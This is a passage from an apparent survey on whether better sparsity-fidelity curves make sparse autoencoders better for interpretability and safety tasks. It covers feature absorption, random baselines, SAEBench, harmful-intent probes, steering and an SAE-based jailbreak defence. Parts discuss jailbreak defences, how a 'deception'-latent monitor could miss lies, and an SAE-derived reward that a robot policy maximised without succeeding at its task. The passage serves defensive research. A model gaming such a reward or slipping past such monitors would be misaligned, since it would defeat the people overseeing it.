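| SmoothLLM | 7.0 | 55 | 51 | 1.6 |

Self-Defend is clearly the best defence when usefulness is measured by GSM8K, because it gives the fewest harmful answers and loses no accuracy. But it loses more on health questions than any other defence in the table. SmoothLLM loses a lot in mathematics and almost nothing on health. It also ran the model several times per request, and energy use rose more than fivefold, an increase that neither accuracy nor refusal would show.

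In Zhang and colleagues' test, the perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, did not reduce accuracy on either exam, but it refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests on all six models. Exam questions pass the filter more easily, perhaps because they are written more carefully than what people usually type. The filter might do more good against some automated attacks, which the test didn't include. Despite the high refusal rate, Zhang and colleagues recommend such filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and cost little to run.

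## How can a sparsity-fidelity curve improve without better features?

Researchers hope that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a better sparsity-fidelity curve also has latents that stand for real concepts. But they train SAEs on almost the same two quantities that they plot. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

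The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the active latents' values, used instead of their count because a count doesn't change smoothly as training adjusts the weights. TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents directly, so they drop the second term and training minimises only the error. Neither version has a term for meaning, so an SAE will give a concept its own latent only where that helps reconstruct the activations accurately with few active latents.

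Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. Every possible activation vector can have its own latent, whose direction is that vector. The error is then zero and L0 is 1, the best possible result on the plot. But the dictionary is only a list of everything the model might represent. Two sentences about pigs would activate two unrelated latents, and the SAE's description of them would not show what they have in common.

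OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) describes the same case in a footnote and says that improving the curve is "not always strictly better". Gao et al. also considered it unfair to compare errors between SAEs of different widths, because a low error is easier to reach with more latents. In their tests, though, wider SAEs were also generally better at recovering known concepts.

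No real dictionary is close to infinitely wide, so this case proves only that a good curve doesn't guarantee a good SAE. At ordinary widths, an SAE's position on the plot can improve in less obvious ways.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept stops activating on some examples of that concept because a latent for a more specific one activates in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and showed how the training loss causes it.

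Karvonen and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with pigs and mammals. Suppose a language model represents "mammal" and "pig" with perpendicular directions $m$ and $p$, each of length 1. If we ignore everything else in the text, a token about a cow has activation $m$, and a token about a pig has activation $m + p$, because every pig is a mammal. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each concept, and both latents are active on tokens about pigs.

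Training can make the dictionary sparser with two changes:

- The pig latent's decoder direction changes from $p$ to $p + m$, so this latent alone reconstructs a pig token exactly.
- The mammal latent's encoder direction changes from $m$ to $m - p$. On a pig token its value is now $(m-p)\cdot(m+p) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so it is inactive. On a cow token its value is still 1.

The table counts the active latents if 10% of tokens concern mammals and a fifth of those concern pigs.

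| Token | Share of tokens | Active latents before | Active latents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 2% | mammal, pig | pig |
| Other mammal | 8% | mammal | mammal |
| Neither | 90% | none | none |
| Average number active | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The SAE uses 0.02 fewer latents per token, and its reconstructions are still perfect. This is a small reduction for an SAE with an L0 of 50, but a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents could contain many such pairs, and a hundred of them would reduce L0 by two. A TopK SAE would have lower error instead, because it could use another latent on each pig token.

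The mammal latent now misses a fifth of all mammal tokens. A researcher could easily overlook this, because every token that activates the latent still concerns a mammal. Chanin and colleagues warn that the problem matters most when someone needs a latent to catch every instance of a behaviour such as bias or deception. A monitor built on a "deception" latent might miss one kind of lie every time.

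Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, using $m - \delta p$ for the mammal latent's encoder and $p + \delta m$ for the pig latent's decoder. Reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$. In the pig example, the average sum of the latents' values is

$$0.02\,(2-\delta) + 0.08$$

which falls steadily from 0.12 to 0.10 as $\delta$ rises. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the training loss, although L0 itself drops only at the end, when the mammal latent becomes completely inactive on pigs.

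Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data built from four features. When the features appeared independently, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could appear only alongside a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features.

They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, the public library of SAEs. One latent activates on most tokens that start with S but not on the word "short", for which the SAE has a separate latent. The "short" latent's direction contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent's. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount. When the researchers switched it off, the language model lost much of its evidence that "short" starts with S. After they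 removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

"A Is for Absorption" reports some absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so a researcher who moves along the curve to a lower L0 is likely to get more of it. SAEBench measures absorption too, and the amount differs between SAE designs.

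### Split and merged concepts

Widening an SAE can also cause feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. A latent for mathematics might become separate latents for algebra and geometry. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l. Splitting is less troubling than absorption because someone can find the separate latents and combine them. But it makes the number of latents for a topic depend on the SAE's width as well as on how the language model represents that topic.

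*C2R* (2026) attributes both effects to a loss that scores each token separately, and so doesn't reward an SAE for using the same latent whenever the same concept appears. The paper adds a term that encourages this consistency across tokens, and reports less splitting and absorption without reducing reconstruction quality. This kind of improvement would be hard to detect on a sparsity-fidelity plot.

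An SAE can also improve its curve by merging concepts that often appear together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictionary has one latent left for "doctor" and "hospital", whose directions again have length 1 and are at right angles. The two concepts appear together on 5% of tokens, and each appears alone on another 1%. A latent for "doctor" alone is active on 6% of tokens and leaves an average squared error of 0.06, because nothing represents "hospital". A latent for the pair, active only when both are present, is active on 5% of tokens and leaves an error of 0.02. The merged latent is sparser and has lower error, but it doesn't represent either concept individually.

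Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. In their simplified model, whenever the best SAE at a given sparsity mixes concepts, an SAE with one concept per latent can match its error only by using more active latents. Successfully separating the concepts could therefore make the curve worse. The proof assumes that concepts have perpendicular directions and are either fully present or absent, which may not be true of real activations.

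A large enough penalty on active latents can make merging worthwhile even when it increases the error. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, considered families of concepts such as apple, banana and pear, which a single "fruit" latent could replace. Suppose that $k$ members of the family are active at once, that each differs from the shared direction by a distance $\alpha$, and that every active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ in total. The shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

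$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two active fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, an SAE that minimises this objective would record only that a fruit is present. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the point where the shared latent took over to within 15% in all 30 settings tested.

### Equal error, different information

Two SAEs can also have the same sparsity and the same error but lose different information. Suppose the first number in an activation vector is 1 if a statement is a lie, and the second is 1 if it is in French. A lie in English has the activation (1, 0), and a true statement in French has (0, 1). One SAE erases the first number and another erases the second. For these two statements, both SAEs have a total squared error of 1 and an average of half an active latent, so they share a point on the plot. But only the SAE that keeps the first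 number can be used to detect lies.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that such a difference can arise even when neither reconstruction erases anything. The proof concerns linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations. A researcher trains one probe on the original activations and a new one on the reconstructions, then compares their outputs.

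In Deshpande's example, two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A stretches only the first, to (1.5, 0), and reconstruction B stretches only the second, to (0, 1.5). Deshpande sets the probes' penalty on large weights to 0.5. A probe trained to output 1 for one token and 0 for the other then outputs $t^2/(t^2+1)$ for the token labeled 1, where $t$ is the length of that token's vector.

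| Activations | Squared error | L0 | Output of first token's probe | Output of second token's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

A changes only the first probe's output, and B changes only the second's. The average change over both probes is also the same, so a researcher would have to know which property mattered to choose between them.

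Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair used the usual objective, and the other added a term that penalised changes in what probes could read. The added term reduced those changes by 10.6% to 11.4%. Reconstruction error differed by less than half a percent within each pair, and L0 was about 31 for both SAEs, so a sparsity-fidelity plot would have shown almost no difference between them.

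The new SAEs weren't better for every purpose. The ordinary SAE preserved the output clearly better on about 9% of randomly chosen probe targets. GPT-2 did 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse with the new reconstructions at choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. In a pair of SAEs trained on another model, Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse with the new SAE. An SAE can preserve what a newly trained probe can read without preserving how the language model uses that information or giving each concept its own latent.

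### Random baselines

If a good curve isn't enough, researchers could check whether a trained SAE does better than one made largely of random parts, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026).

Four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, were trained on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs captured about 71% of the variance in the activations at nearly the same sparsity. However, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

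Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there they compared trained SAEs with three baselines:

- A frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction and never changes it. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
- A frozen encoder uses random directions to decide when latents are active. Training adjusts the thresholds for activation and the decoder.
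- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one turn by at most about 37 degrees.

The table shows their averages over three runs for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately a classifier can identify a concept, such as sentiment or a programming language, from one or five latents. For one latent, guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

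| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their baselines as matching trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on every test. They also had a language model describe each latent and predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the trained one, but they ran this test only once. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

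Trained SAEs beat the baselines more consistently on fidelity than on the practical tests. Across models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, but in only 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing. Some of the nonsignificant differences may be real but too small to detect with three runs per SAE.

The experiment therefore shows that a large lead in fidelity can bring only a small gain in practical use, not that a random dictionary can have as good a curve as a trained one. The frozen decoder explained 28 points less variance than the trained SAE but lost only 3 points of one-latent probing accuracy. It also beat the soft-frozen decoder at five-latent probing, despite explaining much less variance. This reversal didn't clearly recur on a later layer of Gemma or on Llama 3 8B.

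The baselines may have succeeded partly because they were so large. Each SAE for Gemma had 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of these will match a given concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 1 means identical. A latent that turns by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such latents have almost no chance of closely matching a concept's direction, but a probe or an edit may not need a close match. With a tighter limit of about 18 degrees, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but a latent could still reach a similarity of 0.31 with such a concept.

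They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* supports the criticism with results from SAEs trained normally on language models with random weights. In many settings, their fidelity and interpretability scores were similar to those of SAEs trained on real language models. Some of their latents may have been genuinely interpretable, since even a random network passes on information about which word it received. But the scores couldn't show that an SAE had found anything the language model had learned.

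A stricter test can separate an SAE from random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which studied a language model's activations on clinical-trial protocols, named each latent and tested it on passages written to fit that name. Random directions can pass this test because they are active on almost any text, so the paper also used passages written for a different latent's name, where a high score is a bad sign. On these passages, random directions and individual neurons scored 36% to 66%, while SAE latents scored 2% to 4%. The random directions had no trained parts, so they were easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines.

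Another test is whether SAEs trained from different random starting points end up with similar latents. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* applied this test to a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off after about 20 passes through the data, at which point the latents of separately trained SAEs were no more alike than random directions. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 passes, ending at 2.4 times the random level. On Pythia-410M, a larger language model, it reached more than four times that level with enough training. These SAEs did find something beyond random directions, but a researcher who stopped training when the error levelled off would have missed most of it.

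## Do sparse autoencoders with better curves do better on safety tasks?

Feature absorption and the random baselines show that a sparsity-fidelity curve can mislead. Finding out whether it misleads people choosing between real designs requires training many SAEs and testing them all on something other than sparsity and fidelity. Karvonen and colleagues did this for SAEBench, training more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with target L0 values from 20 to 640. Every SAE saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

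Four of the seven designs are ReLU (the original), Gated, TopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active latents than another. P-annealing gradually brings the sparsity penalty closer to a true count of active latents. Matryoshka changes the reconstruction part of the loss.

The benchmark has eight measures. The first, loss recovered, gives the usual curve. Four others are absorption, sparse probing (probing with only a few latents), an automated interpretability score and a test of removing dangerous knowledge. RAVEL tests editing one fact without altering others, and SCR and TPP test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept from a classifier without affecting others.

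### The curve's ranking and the other rankings

For the largest SAEs on Gemma with an L0 below 100, the ranking on the curve from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. The table compares the top and bottom of that ranking with results on three of the other measures, at the sparsity levels researchers normally use.

| Measure | Best design | Worst design |
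|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK | ReLU |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka | Too close to call |

Matryoshka also came first on SCR and TPP, so it led on five of the eight measures. Its lead was 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. A developer who chose by the curve would have picked BatchTopK over the design that did best on most of the other tests. The Matryoshka SAEs in this comparison were BatchTopK SAEs with a different training loss, so the activation function can't be the reason the ranking reversed.

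The curve did identify the worst design, ReLU, which came last on loss recovered and lost to every other design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks similarly helped identify image classifiers with no defence. But the order was unreliable even near the bottom of the SAE ranking, since p-annealing consistently beat Gated on absorption and lost to it on loss recovered.

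ReLU SAEs finished last on the curve but did about as well as the others on the test closest to a safety task, which uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The researchers find latents that are active on biology text but rarely on ordinary text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. An SAE scores well if this lowers the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions while keeping at least 99% accuracy on unrelated ones. The layer an SAE is trained on could matter much more than its design. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on the public Gemma Scope SAEs, those from the latest of the three layers they tried scored near zero at every width. However, they had only one usable set of questions, because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others to have much knowledge to remove.

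Matryoshka's advantage has limits too. Above an L0 of 200, it was often not the best design, and the highest one-latent probing scores at any L0 came from large ReLU SAEs in that range. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR, and the other tests that rely on labelled concepts also gave substantially different results than on Gemma, although the curves looked much the same. Karvonen and colleagues think a model this small may not represent concepts such as professions clearly enough for the tests to work. If so, the Pythia results are weak evidence about the designs, and the main evidence that the curve misleads comes from one layer of one model.

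### How Matryoshka training works

Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced Matryoshka SAEs in December 2024 and named them after Russian nesting dolls. Ordinary training lowers the reconstruction error of the whole dictionary. Matryoshka training also lowers the error of several smaller dictionaries nested inside it, each made of the first $m$ latents. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from those latents alone, and the sizes are $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the main part of the loss is

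$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

The last term is the ordinary error. The earlier terms push general concepts into the first latents, because a small dictionary has too few entries to use any on rare details.

The pig example from the previous section, where a pig token has the activation $m + p$, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the mammal latent but not the pig latent. If the mammal latent is active on pigs, the small dictionary reconstructs $m$ and leaves a squared error of 1. If the pig latent has absorbed $m$, the mammal latent is inactive on pigs, so the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and leaves a squared error of 2. Absorption still makes the full dictionary sparser, but it now doubles the small dictionary's error on every pig token.

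The extra terms are also why Matryoshka SAEs do worse on the curve. Ordinary training minimises only the full dictionary's error at a given L0, so adding other terms can at best leave that error unchanged. In the example, the SAE goes back to using two latents for the pig where one would do, which leaves one fewer for everything else in the token. In practice the difference was small. Between an L0 of 100 and 500, most designs had about the same loss recovered, and only p-annealing and ReLU were clearly worse.

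Matryoshka training directly counteracts absorption, so its win on that measure is the least surprising. Its results on RAVEL and sparse probing are better evidence of wider benefits, but the probing scores differed little between designs.

### Detecting harmful intent

None of SAEBench's measures tests whether an SAE can help catch a dangerous request. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use SAEs for this with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They wanted a classifier that detects a user's harmful intent from the model's activations, even when the prompt looks unlike the classifier's training data.

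They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into complying. They also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a harmful-looking text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections. Its jailbreaks and innocent instructions, such as a request for synonyms of the key words, did not appear in training.

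The baseline was a linear probe on the full activation vector. Smith and colleagues scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the linear probe scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

Probes on SAE latents did worse than the linear probe. A single latent couldn't separate even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

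Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions from the original Gemma Scope SAEs scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstructions kept nearly all the information relevant to harmful intent.

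The comparison understates what SAEs contributed. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for finding harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final test. Without the SAEs, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

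### Probing on 113 datasets

One task could be a bad match for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline made the front page. The five were logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs.

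To avoid favouring either side, they simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's test scores. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

SAEs brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression when the researchers gave some training examples the wrong label. SAEs might be expected to help more with such poor data, because their latents already correspond to concepts.

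On eight datasets with altered test prompts, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one dataset, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent detected it almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99), but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent did not activate at all on the French phrase.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which may be due to the choice of baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues read activations at the last token only, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use latents from every token in the prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to use every token.

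### Does rank on the curve predict rank on the task?

SAEs fell short of simpler probes in the harmful-intent test and on the 113 datasets, but these comparisons don't show whether the best SAE on the curve is also the best SAE for the task. For example, if a linear probe scores 0.95 and three SAEs score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, all three score below the probe, but their ranking on the curve could still match their ranking on the task perfectly.

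Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE versions from SAEBench, including two kinds of ReLU, by measuring how well probes on 16 latents did across their datasets. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. It is also only a rough test of whether better curves help, because newer SAEs don't always have better curves. P-annealing is newer than Gated and TopK but has a worse curve, and Matryoshka is the newest but has only the fifth-best curve.

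Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs in the Gemma Scope library consistently recover more of the language model's loss at the same L0, from 16,000 latents up to a million, in layers that included layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the library's SAEs at that layer and found that width hardly mattered, with the narrowest SAEs very slightly ahead. Widening the SAE therefore improved the curve but not the probes, and in SAEBench it also made absorption worse. Anyone who picked the outermost curve in the library would have ended up with a much larger SAE and gained nothing on these tasks, though a careful researcher might refuse to compare curves across widths.

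Smith and colleagues trained their chat SAEs from scratch or by fine-tuning, with and without resetting some latents. The versions hardly differed at detecting harmful intent, and the team suspected their test was too noisy to reveal small differences. They didn't report how the versions compared on the curve, so this result can't show whether the curve predicts success.

The same team did find that SAEs with a slightly worse curve could have somewhat better interpretability scores. Some latents in JumpReLU SAEs are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and seldom have a clear meaning. L0 is an average, so it can stay low despite a few such latents if others are rarely active. The team added a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. This removed most of the frequently active latents, with slightly more reconstruction error at the same L0. When the team averaged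 interpretability scores with more weight on frequently active latents, the new SAEs tended to score higher than the standard ones. An unweighted average showed no clear pattern, and the team didn't test the new SAEs on a practical task.

Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritize basic SAE research. They recommended that future SAE work focus "much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more on the faults that hold SAEs back on real tasks.

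### Steering, and whether interpretability predicts it

Researchers also use SAEs to change a model's behaviour. In steering, they add a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, in the hope that the concept will appear in the output. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, scores steering by having a language model rate each output from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean

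$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which punishes a failure on any one of them. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 2, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs on this benchmark. Like the probing studies, this result compares SAEs with alternatives and doesn't show which SAE steers best.

A developer who distrusts the curve might choose an SAE by its interpretability score instead. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench and its steering with AxBench, then checked whether the more interpretable SAE in every possible pair also steered better.

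They summarize the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, with a correction for ties. Over all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.30. If there are few ties, that means about 65% of pairs agreed and 35% disagreed. A developer who used an interpretability score to choose between two SAEs would therefore do better than chance, but would still often choose wrongly.

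The relationship was strongest among very sparse SAEs, with a $\tau$ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at 520. Averaged over all six sparsity levels, $\tau$ was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. These figures matter most for choosing a design at a given sparsity, but each level has only 15 SAEs, spread across the three language models.

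Many latents have little effect on what a model writes, however interpretable they are. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's predictions for the next token. This raised steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared, possibly because dropping the weak latents left smaller differences between SAEs. The steering test also had only ten instructions for each concept, five of them reserved for choosing how strongly to steer, and the noise in such a small test weakens a correlation. None of these concepts was specifically about safety, so the study doesn't show whether an interpretable SAE is better at, say, making a model refuse dangerous requests.

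### A defence built on SAEs

SAEs have had more success in a defence against jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) used public SAEs that other groups had trained for interpretability. Its method, CC-Delta, compares a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak. It looks at the latents on the words that both versions share, and uses a statistical test to find latents that the jailbreak consistently raises or lowers. When the model later answers a user, CC-Delta shifts those latents back towards the values they take without the jailbreak.

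The closest competing method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which also shifts activations by an average difference but without an SAE. The table shows results for both methods at the safest setting that lowered no single measure of usefulness by more than 10 points. It also includes a simple defence that adds to the prompt a reminder to behave responsibly. Each cell gives safety under 12 kinds of jailbreak, then usefulness, which is an average of exam accuracy, instruction following and fluency. Both are out of 100.

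| Model | Untreated | CC-Delta | CAA | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 60.1 / 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 63.8 / 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 64.1 / 85.1 |

CC-Delta made every model safer. It clearly beat CAA on safety for Llama and Qwen, though with some loss of usefulness, and the two methods performed almost equally on Gemma 2 9B. Results against other defences were mixed. On Llama, the reminder was safer and preserved more usefulness than CC-Delta at this setting. On Qwen, latent adversarial training also beat CC-Delta on both measures, scoring 79.5 for safety and 83.1 for usefulness, although it used about twice as much training data.

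CC-Delta's lead over CAA was larger against the adaptive attack PAIR. When each measure of usefulness was allowed to fall by up to 25 points, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety from 17.3 to 66.7, while CAA raised it only to 18.3. CC-Delta's training data didn't include PAIR, so the latents it selected were useful beyond the jailbreaks in that data.

Once someone has chosen the latents and the size of the shift, the intervention adds one fixed vector to the activations. The SAE only helps find a good vector, and the method of selecting latents matters just as much as the SAE. When Assogba and colleagues shifted latents without matching the shared words or running the statistical test, the model became safe but nearly useless. Matching the shared words without an SAE didn't work either.

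They also checked whether the SAE's quality mattered by running the defence with 13 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sparsity at the same layer. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted the balance between safety and usefulness, so a developer can't use those two numbers to pick the best SAE. But these SAEs trade sparsity against fidelity in the expected way, which places them at different points along one curve, so the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs with a better curve do better. Testing that would mean running the same defence with, for example, a BatchTopK and a ReLU SAE at matched sparsity.

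The latents that made the defence work were not especially easy to understand. Of the 25 highest-ranked on Llama, the first seems to concern freedom of speech and assembly, but others have labels such as health-conscious drinks or web links. This fits the weak relationship that Wang and colleagues found between interpretability and steering.

### Using latents as a reward

CC-Delta changes latents by a fixed amount, but a developer could also treat them as a score to maximise. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a small 2026 experiment that did this with Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. An SAE trained on the model's activations had latents that tracked the task and its stages, and in a small pilot some were associated with success. The researchers turned these latents into a reward, generated several candidate action sequences at a time, and had the robot carry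 out the highest-scoring one.

The reward rose well above what random choices earned, but the robot did no better at its task. Octo-Base on its own succeeded in all four test episodes, and the researchers' own procedure for sampling actions succeeded in three. With the SAE reward, the robot succeeded in one of four, the same as when it chose actions at random. Four episodes are too few to show that the reward did harm, since a drop from three successes to one could easily be chance. The result is still a warning about using latents as rewards, because a latent can correlate with success when the robot acts normally but stop correlating once the robot picks actions to activate it, a pattern known as causal Goodhart.

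### Finding concepts nobody has named

Some researchers think that detecting known concepts is the wrong test for SAEs. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the target concept, whereas an SAE learns without labels and may divide up the same information differently. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in response to DeepMind's results that even a perfect SAE might not give better probes on unfamiliar data. In that view, the harmful-intent test examined whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few understandable concepts, which may be false however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that safety researchers care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. But he agreed that the best uses of SAEs so far had mostly been discovery and suggesting hypotheses.

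Marks thinks SAEs are most promising when nobody has data that isolate the unwanted concept. Suppose every professor in a training set is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained to tell the professions apart may rely on gender, and no example in the data separates gender from profession. A person who can interpret an SAE's latents could remove the ones about gender without any new labels. Marks helped develop a method that does this, but other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. That made Marks less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases, where no simple list of words captures the problem.

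Other discoveries made with SAEs have also turned out to be possible without them. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, which led them to suspect labelling errors in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. They checked 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote of three language models disagreed with the dataset's labels on a quarter of them. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where an ordinary logistic regression classifier disagreed with the dataset. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the latent was right considerably more often than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

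## How reliable are the downstream tests that contradict the curves?

Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven on SAEBench's sparsity-fidelity curve but led on five of the benchmark's eight measures. This is good evidence that the curve misleads only if those five measures are sound. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests by repeating runs on one SAE, comparing results with known features in synthetic data, and examining how scores behaved during training. Two tests failed, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, recommends that researchers avoid both.

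### How SCR and TPP work

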